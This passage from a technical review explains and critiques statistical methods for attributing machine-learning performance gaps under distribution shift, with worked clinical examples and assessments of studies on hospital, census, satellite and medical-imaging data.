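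### Matching the target with the smallest change in weights

Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA) leaves the cases as they are and changes their weights. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose the weights that keep the data closest to the source in KL divergence, among all those that reproduce selected averages from the target. If Φ(x) lists the quantities to match, the weight of source case i is

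exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ξ · Φ(xⱼ))

where ξ contains one number for each quantity. The method finds ξ by minimising a convex function, so there is a single solution. If no weighting of the source can reproduce the target's averages, the method matches the nearest ones that it can reach, and so represents a milder shift than the real one.

The choice of Φ matters because different distributions can have the same average. Data split evenly between −1 and 1 have the same mean as data split evenly between −2 and 2, but a classifier with a threshold at 1.5 puts all of the first set in one class and divides the second between two. Amoukou and colleagues therefore sort each feature into ten bins and match the share of cases in each bin. They do the same for the model's predictions, which helps account for shifts in correlations between features that binning each feature separately would miss.

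These weights depend only on the inputs, so the reweighted data keep the source's P(Y | X). EPA estimates the gap that covariate shift alone would produce. Its theoretical guarantee rests on a weaker-looking assumption than an unchanged P(Y | X), namely that some model in the class under study does well on both the reweighted source and the target. The error in the estimate is at most

discrepancy + λ

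The discrepancy measures how much the disagreement between any two models can differ from one set of inputs to the other, and it is zero if Φ is rich enough. The second term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the two datasets that any one model can achieve. The result holds for losses that obey the triangle inequality, such as the error rate, but not for squared error.

Calculating λ requires outcomes from the target. λ is also large whenever outcomes are uncertain, although the paper's assumption that the outcome is a fixed function of the inputs rules this out. In the toy example with unchanged mortality, the best classifier predicts that everyone survives and is wrong for 12.5% of patients in both datasets. The bound then allows for an error of 25 percentage points, even though the estimate is exactly right.

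To explain the shift, EPA assumes a sparse joint shift with a unique smallest set of responsible features. For each candidate set, it reweights the source to match the target on those features and estimates the remaining KL divergence from the target. It then picks the smallest set whose divergence is within 5% of the lowest.

This works well in the previous section's example, in which kidney failure causes anaemia and only kidney failure becomes more common. Reweighting on kidney failure also gives the correct share of patients with anaemia, so the remaining distance is zero. Reweighting on anaemia leaves a distance of 0.056 nats, so EPA selects kidney failure alone.

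EPA outputs a list of features without attributing an amount of loss to them. It selects features by how well they account for the shift in the data, so the list can include a feature whose shift did not affect the model. To attribute an amount of loss, an analyst could calculate the loss on the source data reweighted by the selected features.

### How well EPA estimates and explains

Amoukou and colleagues created 292 covariate shifts from three tabular datasets by splitting the data on one feature at a time. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. EPA's estimates of the target error were off by 0.007 to 0.014 on average, depending on the size of the gap, while estimates using importance weights from a classifier were off by 0.015 to 0.028.

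In a harder test, they also changed the share of positive outcomes from 20% in the source to 50% in the target, which raised the model's error by 0.08 to 0.34. EPA's estimates were off by 0.031 to 0.064, compared with 0.098 to 0.249 for the classifier weights. EPA did well even though P(Y | X) had changed, probably because matching the predictions gives more weight to cases with positive outcomes. On census data from different states and years, EPA was off by 0.055 in the group where the error rose by 0.24 to 0.34, while the alternatives were off by at least 0.163.

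EPA's advantage in explanation was smaller. Among covariate shifts that lowered the error by up to 0.075, EPA found the responsible feature 71% of the time, against 60% and 29% for two versions of the earlier method from Chen and colleagues. Among joint shifts that raised the error by 0.15 to 0.21, the figures were 86%, 83% and 23%. EPA took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 448 seconds for the better of the two versions.

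Every shift in the explanation tests came from splitting the data on one feature, so the sparsity assumption held by construction. The tests left out the census shifts, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

### Explaining a change in predictions

Unlabelled data are enough to explain a change in the model's predictions. For example, a bank may want to know why its model approves more loans this year, whether or not the approvals are correct. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of subgroups.

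For a decision tree, each player is the probability that a case passes the test at one branching point, given that it reaches that point. Suppose a tree predicts a 5% risk of death for patients aged 75 or under, 10% for older patients without kidney failure and 30% for older patients with it. In the source, 30% of patients are over 75, and half of those have kidney failure. In the target, 50% are over 75, and 60% of those have kidney failure.

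The average prediction rises from 9.5% to 13.5%. Changing only the age mix adds 3 percentage points, and changing only the rate of kidney failure among older patients adds 0.6. The Shapley values are 3.2 points for age and 0.8 for kidney failure. They add up to the full 4-point rise because the tree's average prediction depends only on these two factors.

For a random forest or a neural network, SHAPSHIFT uses a single tree to define the subgroups. The model's average prediction within a subgroup can then differ between source and target. The method treats these differences as one extra player and reports that player's share of the change as unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, this share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on the tree. The method picks the tree with the lowest unexplained share, but another tree could explain nearly as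 much with different subgroups.

On 250 shifts in American census data, the unexplained share averaged below 6% for every type of model. Bewley and colleagues also reweighted the data to change each subgroup's share separately, and the median correlation between the effects and SHAPSHIFT's Shapley values was above 0.998. For two baselines adapted from the transport maps of Kulinski and Inouye, the correlations were 0.875 and 0.755. The comparison somewhat favors SHAPSHIFT, because its values come from almost the same reweighting that its test uses, while the test for the baselines moves cases.

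The average prediction can change without affecting the loss. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for one group and 90% for another, and both figures are correct. The expected squared error is 0.09 in each group. If the high-risk group grows from 20% to 60% of patients, the average prediction rises from 26% to 58%, but the squared error, log loss and error rate all stay the same. SHAPSHIFT would correctly explain the 32-point rise in predictions, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. Conversely, if only mortality rises in the toy example, the loss increases but the predictions stay the same.

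Explanation shift is even less directly related to the loss. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a difference between the Shapley explanations of individual predictions in the training data and in new data. The method trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the model uses its features in the same way as before. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients show which features are responsible.

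The method can detect shifts that tests on single features miss. In one simulation, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while the distribution of each stayed the same. Separate tests of the features detected no shift (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests of the explanations gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The method also ignores shifts in features that the model does not use.

Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the explanations shift but the predictions do not. The model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The sum has the same distribution as before, although each feature contributes differently. If the outcome is still the sum plus the same noise, the loss has not changed, so an alarm about performance would be false. They say their method does not overcome the impossibility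 results and offers hints about how the model and the data now interact.

### Bounding the change when a new model replaces the old one

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the change in error when the model changes and the evaluation data stay the same, which is the reverse of a performance gap. For example, a hospital might retrain its model on data from new scanners and want to know whether the new model will still work for patients examined with the old ones. The framework assumes that P(Y | X) is the same for both sets of data.

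Write Q for the old model, trained on the source, and Q̃ for the new one, trained on the shifted data. The absolute change in source loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- the old model's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its average loss over the whole source population and its loss on its own training sample
- the new model's generalisation gap, calculated in the same way on the shifted data
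- the difference between the two models' losses on their own training samples
- the covariate-shift penalty, which is the difference between the new model's loss on the shifted data and on the source

The third term mixes a change of data with a change of model, so Anjidani and colleagues split it again. They bound the part due to the model by how far apart the two models' outputs are on the shifted inputs. They bound the covariate-shift penalty by the model's sensitivity to its inputs multiplied by the transport distance between the two input distributions.

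Without the absolute values, the four differences add up to the exact change in loss. Suppose the old model has a loss of 0.08 on its training sample and 0.10 on the source population. The new model has a loss of 0.09 on its training sample, 0.13 on the shifted population and 0.11 on the source population, so replacing the old model with the new one raises the source loss by 0.01.

| Term | Signed difference | Term in the bound |
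|---|---|---|
| Old model's generalisation gap | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| New model's generalisation gap | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference between training losses | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Covariate-shift penalty | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | +0.01 | 0.09 |

The bound is nine times the actual change. The new model's generalisation gap makes up 44% of the bound, but that doesn't mean it caused 44% of the change. The covariate-shift term offsets part of the increase, because the new model does better on the source than on the shifted data, but it still adds to the bound. The four terms could all be positive even if the two models had the same source loss. The practical version of TRACE inflates them further by replacing some of the differences with upper limits.

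A bound can still help a hospital decide which updates to check first. Anjidani and colleagues combine the model-change and covariate-shift components into a score and report that it correlates strongly with the size of the change in loss on synthetic and image data. The score has no sign, so it could also be high when the new model performs better on the source, and the hospital would need labelled source cases to find out.

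## What happens when a shifting cause is unobserved

Zhang and colleagues' Shapley method assumes that the data include every variable in the causal graph, but hospital records seldom do. If a missing variable influences both the inputs and the outcome and changes between environments, several observed distributions change at once, and the attribution divides the effect of that one cause among them.

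### One hidden cause, several kinds of shift

Suppose that some intensive-care patients have an infection that nobody tests for. Call it U. It affects 25% of patients in the source and 50% in the target. Low blood pressure occurs in 75% of infected patients and 25% of the others. The risk of death depends on both:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Not infected | 5% | 10% |
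| Infected | 25% | 50% |

All of these figures are the same in both hospitals, so only the infection rate differs. The model's one input, X, is whether blood pressure is low. It predicts a 30% risk if so and 7% if not, which is exactly right in the source. An analyst who compares the two hospitals' records would find the following changes:

| Observed quantity | Source | Target | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
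| Patients with low blood pressure | 37.5% | 50% | covariate |
| Patients who die | 15.6% | 25% | label |
| Death rate with low blood pressure | 30% | 40% | concept |
| Death rate with normal blood pressure | 7% | 10% | concept |
| Low blood pressure among those who die | 72% | 80% | change in P(X \| Y) |

P(Y | X) changes even though infection and low blood pressure are as dangerous as before. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, give the reason as a formula, here with U for the hidden cause:

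P(Y | X) = Σ P(U | X) · P(Y | X, U)

The sum runs over the values of U. Half of the patients with low blood pressure are infected in the source and three quarters in the target, so the average risk in this group rises.

The model's average squared error rises from 0.119 to 0.170, a gap of 0.051. Shapley values divide it in three different ways, depending on which distributions the analyst treats as the players:

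| Players | Shares of the gap |
|---|---|
| P(X) and P(Y \| X) | 0.019 and 0.032 |
| P(Y) and P(X \| Y) | 0.051 and about 0 |
| P(U), P(X \| U) and P(Y \| X, U) | 0.051, 0 and 0 |

An analyst without infection data has to use one of the first two rows, and would report either mostly concept shift or pure label shift. These attributions rely on hybrid populations, one of which combines the target's blood pressures with the source's death rates. No change in the infection rate could produce that population, because the rate would have to be 50% and 25% at the same time.

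### A decomposition of predictive information

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden causes like this one are behind most real shifts. They study I(Y; Ŷ), the mutual information between the outcome and the model's prediction Ŷ in data pooled from all environments. Write E for the environment and Φ for the features that the model computes from X before it makes its prediction. Their decomposition is

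I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − ½ I(Φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(Φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

The terms are, in order, conditional informativeness (what the features reveal about the outcome within an environment), variation, label shift, feature shift, concept shift and the residual (information in the features that the prediction does not use).

The derivation needs only the chain rule. Because the model computes Ŷ from Φ alone, the prediction cannot contain information about Y that Φ lacks, so

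I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

The interaction-information identity then brings in the environment. For any three variables,

I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y | E) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) = I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)

The first equality follows from expanding the information that Φ and E jointly have about Y in two orders, and the second from doing the same with the information that Y and E jointly have about Φ. If D is the common value, then I(Φ; Y) = I(Φ; Y | E) + D, and writing D as the average of the last two expressions gives the formula with the factors of 1/2.

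The halves are therefore a choice of presentation. Label shift minus concept shift, without the halves, would work equally well, as would feature shift minus variation. Together the four shift terms contribute only D, the difference between how informative the features are in the pooled data and how informative they are within an environment.

Reddy and colleagues use the formula to classify training methods by which of its terms they change. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, reduces variation. Domain-adversarial training, which removes traces of the environment from the features, reduces feature shift, and the formula shows how this can also lose predictive information.

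The formula doesn't attribute a performance gap, because it describes pooled data and doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. As the paper's appendix notes, a binary classifier that is wrong every time can still have the maximum mutual information of 1 bit. In the infection example, correcting the model's predicted risks for the target would leave I(Y; Ŷ) unchanged.

### Do the shift terms cancel?

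Proposition 4.2 in the May 2025 version makes a stronger claim. If U influences both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, then D is supposed to be zero, which leaves

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment instead of one relation that holds everywhere.

When X causes Y, their proof uses two inequalities inferred from the causal graph. Conditioning on Y opens a path between Φ and E, so they infer that variation is at least as large as feature shift, which means D ≤ 0. Conditioning on Φ partly blocks the paths between Y and E, so they infer that label shift is at least as large as concept shift, which means D ≥ 0. But d-separation, the graphical rule they rely on, shows only which variables can be dependent, not how strongly. Opening a path can weaken a dependence, and blocking one of two paths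 can strengthen it.

A counterexample constructed for this report shows that the claim fails. Two environments are equally common, and U is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other, so E = U. A noise variable N is 1 with probability 0.1, independently of U. X equals U when N is 0 and 1 − U when N is 1. Y is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they agree. The model outputs Ŷ = X. U causes X and Y, and X causes Y, as the proposition requires.

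Y is 1 exactly when N is, which happens 10% of the time regardless of X, so I(Y; Ŷ) = 0. Within either environment, however, X determines Y, so conditional informativeness is the full entropy of a 10% event, 0.469 bits. The residual is zero because the prediction is X itself. The proposition gives 0.469 bits, but the true value is 0. Label shift is 0 and concept shift is 0.469 bits, so the second inequality is the one that fails.

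The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The ICLR slides state the result as a theorem with the same condition on the arrows. They also describe U as continuous, but the result still fails. Let U be spread evenly between 0 and ½ in one environment and between ½ and 1 in the other, and let X and Y depend only on which half U falls in. The joint distribution of X, Y and E is then the same as before.

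The error may be small in less extreme cases. In the infection example, with equal numbers of patients from each hospital, I(Y; Ŷ) is 0.084 bits and the two-term formula gives 0.079 bits. D is slightly positive, so this time the first inequality fails.

The practical advice is still reasonable when a model can identify where a case comes from. In the counterexample, a model given both X and E predicts Y perfectly, while a model given only X learns nothing. The two-term formula doesn't show this difference because it assigns 0.469 bits to the second model. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a companion paper by Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), examines why boosted decision trees cope well with hidden shifts. Its slides start from the two-term formula, so any step in them that needs exact equality has the same problem.

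### Estimates on eight tabular datasets

To test whether hidden confounding shifts occur in practice, Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in eight datasets from Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. All four estimates were above zero in every dataset, and Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden confounding.

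The estimates of concept shift, I(Y; E | X), cannot be right. Every TableShift task has a binary outcome, and nothing can reveal more than 1 bit about a binary outcome, yet seven of the eight estimates are close to 2. The chain rule provides a check, because it ties the four quantities together:

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For hospital readmission, the other three estimates give 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078, while the reported value is 2.032.

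| Dataset | Environments differ in | Label shift | Concept shift as reported | Concept shift from the chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | admission source | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | region | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | region | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | disability status | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | education level | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
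| Diabetes | race | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | body mass index | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (pupils' answers) | school | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The researchers report p-values near zero, but their test cannot detect this kind of error because it compares ten random subsets of the same data, and an estimator with a large bias will produce nearly the same wrong number each time. According to the project's code page, they used npeet, software that estimates mutual information from distances between neighbouring cases. Such estimators are designed for continuous variables, but the outcome and the environment are both categories, which may explain the error.

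The last column is only as reliable as the three estimates behind it. If they are roughly right, all four kinds of shift occur in these data, and label shift and concept shift nearly cancel, with differences between −0.053 and 0.013. So D is close to zero in practice even though the proposition is false. In several of the datasets D has to be close to zero, because it can't exceed the label shift or fall below minus the concept shift, and both are small.

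Finding all four shifts is weak evidence of a hidden cause, because two unrelated changes, one in who lives in a state and one in its eligibility rules for food stamps, would produce the same pattern. The researchers asked the language model GPT-4o for examples of possible hidden causes, and its answers included state economic policies.

In the same study, boosted trees with randomly chosen settings averaged 77% accuracy in new environments across the datasets, compared with 73% for an ordinary neural network and 65% for IRM, also with random settings. After tuning on five datasets, the ordinary network scored 80.9%, a network trained to protect the worst-off group (Group DRO) 79.6%, and IRM 65.5%. IRM's average includes unstable runs on the diabetes data, where its accuracy was 43% with a standard deviation of 32 points.

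Conditional informativeness minus the residual was higher for the more accurate methods, which fits the paper's advice. But any quantity close to I(Y; Ŷ) would also be higher for those methods, and this difference is close to I(Y; Ŷ) by definition when D is small.

### Recording the cause, or a proxy for it

The most direct remedy is to measure U. A proxy, meaning a variable that carries information about U, can do part of the work. Suppose that the hospitals in the infection example introduce a test that is positive for 90% of infected and 10% of uninfected patients. The table compares the target losses of four models:

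| Model | Target loss |
|---|---|
| Original model, blood pressure only | 0.170 |
| Refitted to target data, blood pressure only | 0.165 |
| Trained in the source on blood pressure and the test | 0.155 |
| Trained in the source on blood pressure and infection itself | 0.146 |

Refitting on target data, the usual response to a large concept shift, helps least here. Adding the test as an input helps more, even without target outcomes, because the model can then separate infected from uninfected patients, which makes P(Y | inputs) more stable. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect when they added education to the West Virginia employment data.

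If only the hidden cause has changed, the inputs can serve as a proxy for it. Suppose an earlier study tested source patients for infection, so the analyst knows how infection relates to blood pressure and death. The share of patients with low blood pressure is 0.25 plus half the infection rate. When that share rises to 50%, the infection rate must be 50%, and Bayes' rule then gives the new death rates of 40% and 10% without any data on deaths in the target. This calculation fails if blood pressure has changed for another reason, such as a new monitor.

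Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which Y rises with X in every environment but falls with X in the pooled data, an instance of Simpson's paradox. A linear regression on X alone learned the wrong sign. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, corrected the sign, and adding a covariate related to the hidden cause U reduced the error further. Prashant and colleagues instead train a set of models, one for each value of the hidden cause. According to Reddy and colleagues, this requires discrete proxies and works only for values of the hidden cause that occurred in training.

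Reddy and colleagues found that using every available variable did not consistently give better accuracy in new environments than using only clear and arguable causes of the outcome. They took these two groups from Nastl and Hardt's earlier grouping of the inputs, which put all other variables in a third group. With boosted trees, accuracy was 69.9% with clear causes alone, 76.7% with arguable causes added, and 77.0% with all variables. For three of the other four methods, adding the third group lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

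They also report that concept shift moved in the beneficial direction in about 90% of comparisons. They describe this measure as counting how often a term improves when accuracy improves, but the formula in their appendix does not include accuracy and counts only how often concept shift falls when variables are added.

Their Proposition 4.3 claims that adding a variable informative about the outcome always reduces concept shift. The proof relies on the observation that conditioning "usually reduces mutual information", which has exceptions. Suppose U consists of two independent fair coin flips. One determines the environment, the other is the proxy, and Y is 1 if they differ. Without the proxy, Y is independent of the environment, so there is no concept shift. Given the proxy, the environment determines Y, so concept shift is 1 bit. An analyst should therefore estimate concept shift with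 and without a new variable, using a method such as Oda's two classifiers, before relying on that variable.

Data from several environments can also help to reveal a hidden cause. If mechanisms change independently, two of them should not repeatedly change in the same environments. When they do, a shared unrecorded cause is a plausible explanation. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) develops measures of confounding from such changes, including ways to separate the effects of observed and unobserved causes. A single source and a single target provide only one comparison, which is not enough to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence.

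### Bounding the effect of what stays hidden

If no proxy is available, an analyst can ask how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change the conclusion. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, do this for estimates of target loss that use only unlabelled target data. They assume that the expected loss would be the same in both environments for cases alike in every variable, observed and omitted. Reweighting on the observed variables then misses the true target loss by at most

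ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data determine two of these factors. σ² is the average squared error in predicting the loss from the observed variables, and ν² is the average squared importance weight. The other three describe the omitted variables, and the analyst has to choose them:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight.
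- ρ is the correlation between what they add to the predicted loss and what they add to the weight, and can be set to 1 for the worst case.

In the infection example, reweighting on blood pressure gives a target loss of 0.138, which is 0.033 too low. This error is the concept-shift term of the two-term formula when the inputs change first. Infection would explain 9.5% of the remaining variation in the loss and raise the average squared weight by 25%. With these percentages and σ = 0.207, ν = 1.033 and ρ = 1, the bound on the error is also 0.033, just enough to cover the true loss of 0.170. An analyst who guessed 5% and 10% instead would get a bound of only 0.015 and still underestimate the loss.

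To choose plausible values, Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out some of the observed variables and calculating how strong they would have been as hidden variables. This gives a reference point for the guess, but the actual hidden variable may be stronger than the observed ones.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1's answers to competition mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a public benchmark, and the targets were two altered versions of it, one with superficial changes and one with changes to the problems' logic. The standard estimate, which combines weights with a regression, overestimated performance on both targets, and more so on the one with altered logic. They then raised the product ρ·C_Y·C_D until the bound reached the true performance. The product had to be much larger for the target with altered logic, which they interpret as evidence that the text representations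 miss the logical differences between problems.

That interpretation depends on overlap. Lin and colleagues expect that GPT-4.1 saw the original problems in training but not the altered ones. If so, whether a problem was in the training data is an omitted variable that is true for every source problem and false for every target problem, so no reweighting of the source could make it represent the target. For one of the simpler text representations, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. They read this as a possible sign of a severe failure of overlap.

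The bound can also be used in training. Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the reweighted loss, assuming different strengths for the omitted variables. On sentences rated for how positive they sound, where the source and target differed in what the writers had intended, the models performed best in the target when the product was about 0.8. On hate speech from two websites, they performed best when the product was about 0.06. Larger values eventually made the models worse on both tasks, so it isn't safe to assume a very strong hidden cause by default.

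## What the methods have found on real data

A study on real data can identify which part of the shift caused the performance gap and test whether a repair chosen on that basis reduced it. Most published studies do only the first. Two of the most detailed studies date from 2023, and their authors created some of the shifts, which makes the results easier to check but the conditions less like an ordinary deployment.

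### Deaths in intensive care

The records in the 2023 intensive-care study by Zhang and colleagues come from eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. The four Midwestern hospitals supplied 10,056 records and the four Southern ones 7,836, each with 20 inputs. The researchers used only 250 of the Southern records, to imitate a hospital that has just adopted the model. They also strengthened the age shift by sampling Midwestern patients under 63 for the training data at five times the rate of older ones.

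The Shapley method attributed 0.0108 of the 0.0366 rise in Brier score, or 29.5%, to age. To correct for this, the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training data and fitted a new model, which reduced the gap by 36.6% and improved the Southern Brier score by 10.8%. Retraining on the Southern records, alone or merged with the Midwestern ones, did worse because there were so few Southern records.

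Adding older patients largely undid the researchers' sampling, so the experiment comes close to a test against a known answer. If the 36.6% refers to the original gap, adding these patients reduced it by about 0.013, compared with the 0.011 attributed to age. These amounts need not match exactly, since the new model makes different errors from the old one in both regions. The two percentages, 10.8 and 36.6, have the same digits as the two Brier figures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

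The size of the Southern sample is a more serious problem. For a rare outcome, the squared errors for individual patients could plausibly have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their average over 250 patients would then have a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the whole share attributed to age.

A simulation in the same paper shows that estimating the shares accurately can require a lot of data. The true shares were −0.064 for the inputs and 0.169 for the relation between inputs and outcome. With 1,000 records and the type of classifier used in the study, the root-mean-square errors of the estimates were about 0.07 and 0.18, at least as large as the shares in magnitude. With 50,000 records, the error for the relation between inputs and outcome fell to about 0.04.

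The researchers suggest that a practitioner could next address the mechanism for vital signs given age and demographics, but they did not try this. Later work has mostly improved the method's estimates, as Quintas-Martinez and colleagues did in 2024, or extended the method to medical images.

### Employment in the American census

The census experiments of Cai and colleagues, also from 2023, cover repairs most completely. The table gives DISDE's terms in percentage points of accuracy, then the gain in target accuracy after the repair.

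| What the researchers built in | Harder but familiar inputs | Concept shift | Inputs rare or unseen in the source | Total gap | Gain from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education missing from the inputs | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 | 9 |
| Source with nobody over 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 | 7 |
| Source with too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 | 11 |

In each case, DISDE attributed most of the gap to the kind of shift that Cai and colleagues had built in. They estimated the standard errors of the terms in three ways, and all the estimates were below 1.3 points, so sampling error cannot explain the main results.

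The repairs match the terms less well. In the second case, collecting data on people of all ages recovered only 7 of the 17 points. Cai and colleagues expect employment to be easier to predict for people up to 25, because most of them are still in school. So some of the gap was probably irreducible uncertainty about older people's employment.

In the third case, the largest term was for inputs rare or unseen in the source, which would normally suggest collecting more data. The researchers instead reweighted the data they had, which is the repair they recommend for harder but familiar inputs, and this worked very well. They chose it because the term for harder but familiar inputs was larger than in the second case and because the source contained people of all ages. An analyst who followed only the largest term would have paid for an unnecessary survey. Counting the source data by age would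 have been a better guide.

Reweighting also improved performance by more than the whole gap. It could do so because the gap compares one fixed model's performance in two populations, while reweighting produces a new model. An attribution therefore does not limit how much a new model can improve performance.

### Satellite images and tissue slides

For image data, the result can depend on how the model represents the images. Cai and colleagues studied models that classify the use of land or buildings from satellite images. The training images were taken before 2013 and the target images in 2016 or later, and the two sets also had different mixes of world regions.

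They compared an ordinary neural network with one trained by DANN, a method that tries to make the network's internal features indistinguishable between source and target. DANN was no more accurate on the target images. For each network, they then applied DISDE to the features in its second-to-last layer:

| Training method | Harder but familiar inputs | Concept shift | Inputs rare or unseen in the source | Total gap |
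|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

The images and labels were the same for both networks, but DISDE attributed none of the ordinary network's gap to concept shift and 75% of DANN's. The standard error of each concept-shift term is 0.40, so this difference is too large to be noise. It arises largely because DANN trains its features to have similar distributions in both environments. If the distributions were identical, the two input terms would be zero and any remaining gap would count as concept shift.

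This attribution explains why a repair failed but did not lead to one that worked. It also shows that "concept shift" in a network's features is weak evidence that the relation between the original images and their labels has changed, because that relation could stay the same while the features lose the information needed to predict the label in both periods.

The same caution applies to the second real-data study by Zhang and colleagues, which used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour tissue. The researchers trained a linear model for each hospital and tested it on images from the other four. They assumed the image causes the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at the images.

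The Shapley method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the distribution of the images and little to the relation between images and labels. But the analysis represented the images by features from ResNet-18, a network trained on the general photographs in ImageNet. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with other features, so we don't know whether the result would hold for features from a network trained on tissue images.

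They point out that their result agrees with earlier studies in which methods that adapt a model using unlabelled target images improved performance on Camelyon17. This support is indirect, since they didn't test a repair themselves. One repair they suggest is domain-adversarial training, the family of methods that includes DANN. The satellite experiment shows that such training can shift the gap from the inputs to the relation without making the model more accurate in the target.

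### Scanners and annotators in brain imaging

In December 2025, *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* extended the Shapley method to segmentation models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain images. The data cover 53 patients from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. The causal graph has one mechanism for how a centre acquires the image and another for how an annotator outlines the lesions.

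In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against the other annotators' outlines. In the second, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They evaluated performance with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines, and the F1 score.

| What changed | Score | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to acquisition |
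|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Dice | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Annotator | F1 | 12.8% ± 14.8% | 5.8% ± 12.3% |
| Centre | Dice | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |
| Centre | F1 | 8.4% ± 9.8% | 14.2% ± 12.9% |

On average, the larger share went to the mechanism the researchers had meant to change. The paper does not explain the figures after the ± signs, so it is unclear how much confidence this result deserves. If they are standard errors, the average of 7.4% is less than one standard error from zero, and the study provides very little evidence.

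If they are standard deviations across pairs of annotators, which seems more likely, the average is better supported. Seven annotators give 42 ordered pairs. If the 42 results were independent, the standard error would be 1.4%, but each annotator appears in 12 of the pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Even on this favourable reading, the average is a poor guide to any one pair. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about one pair in five would have a negative share for annotation. The second experiment is also limited because it tested only one new centre, and a hospital with different scanners could get quite different results.

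The smaller shares give some idea of the method's error. A change of annotator should not change how a centre acquires its images, yet the method attributed 1.6% of the change in Dice and 5.8% of the change in F1 to acquisition. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have worked on different patients or changed their habits over time. Noise in the weights could also explain these shares.

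The formula for the weights printed in the segmentation paper omits the second classifier that Zhang and colleagues use, whose only inputs are a variable's parents. As printed, the weight for annotation would also respond to changes in the images, so in the second experiment the method could attribute part of the new centre's effect to annotation.

The researchers recommend standardising annotation when annotators differ and harmonising scanners when centres differ, but they tested neither. They also say future work should check the attributions on synthetic data where the truth is known. Even when a large share of the change in error is attributed to annotation, the model may not need to change. Two experts can disagree about where a lesion ends, and a model that has learned one expert's habits will score worse against the other's annotations without being less useful.

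### Readmission, insurance and subgroups

Feng and colleagues (2024) applied the hierarchical decomposition to two shifts that they did not construct. For the first, they trained a model on 18,873 patients of a large American hospital to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% on 3,750 other patients from the general population to 53% on 3,750 patients with heart failure.

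Most of the drop came from covariate shift. A comparison of means flagged nearly every variable, but the hierarchical method attributed most of the covariate term to two diagnoses: conditions caused by drugs or toxic substances, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

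The detailed attribution helped here by giving the doctors something specific to discuss. But they came up with their explanation after seeing the result, and they might have found other diagnoses plausible too. Feng and colleagues think closing the gap may require changes to both the model and how the hospital works, but they report no attempt at either.

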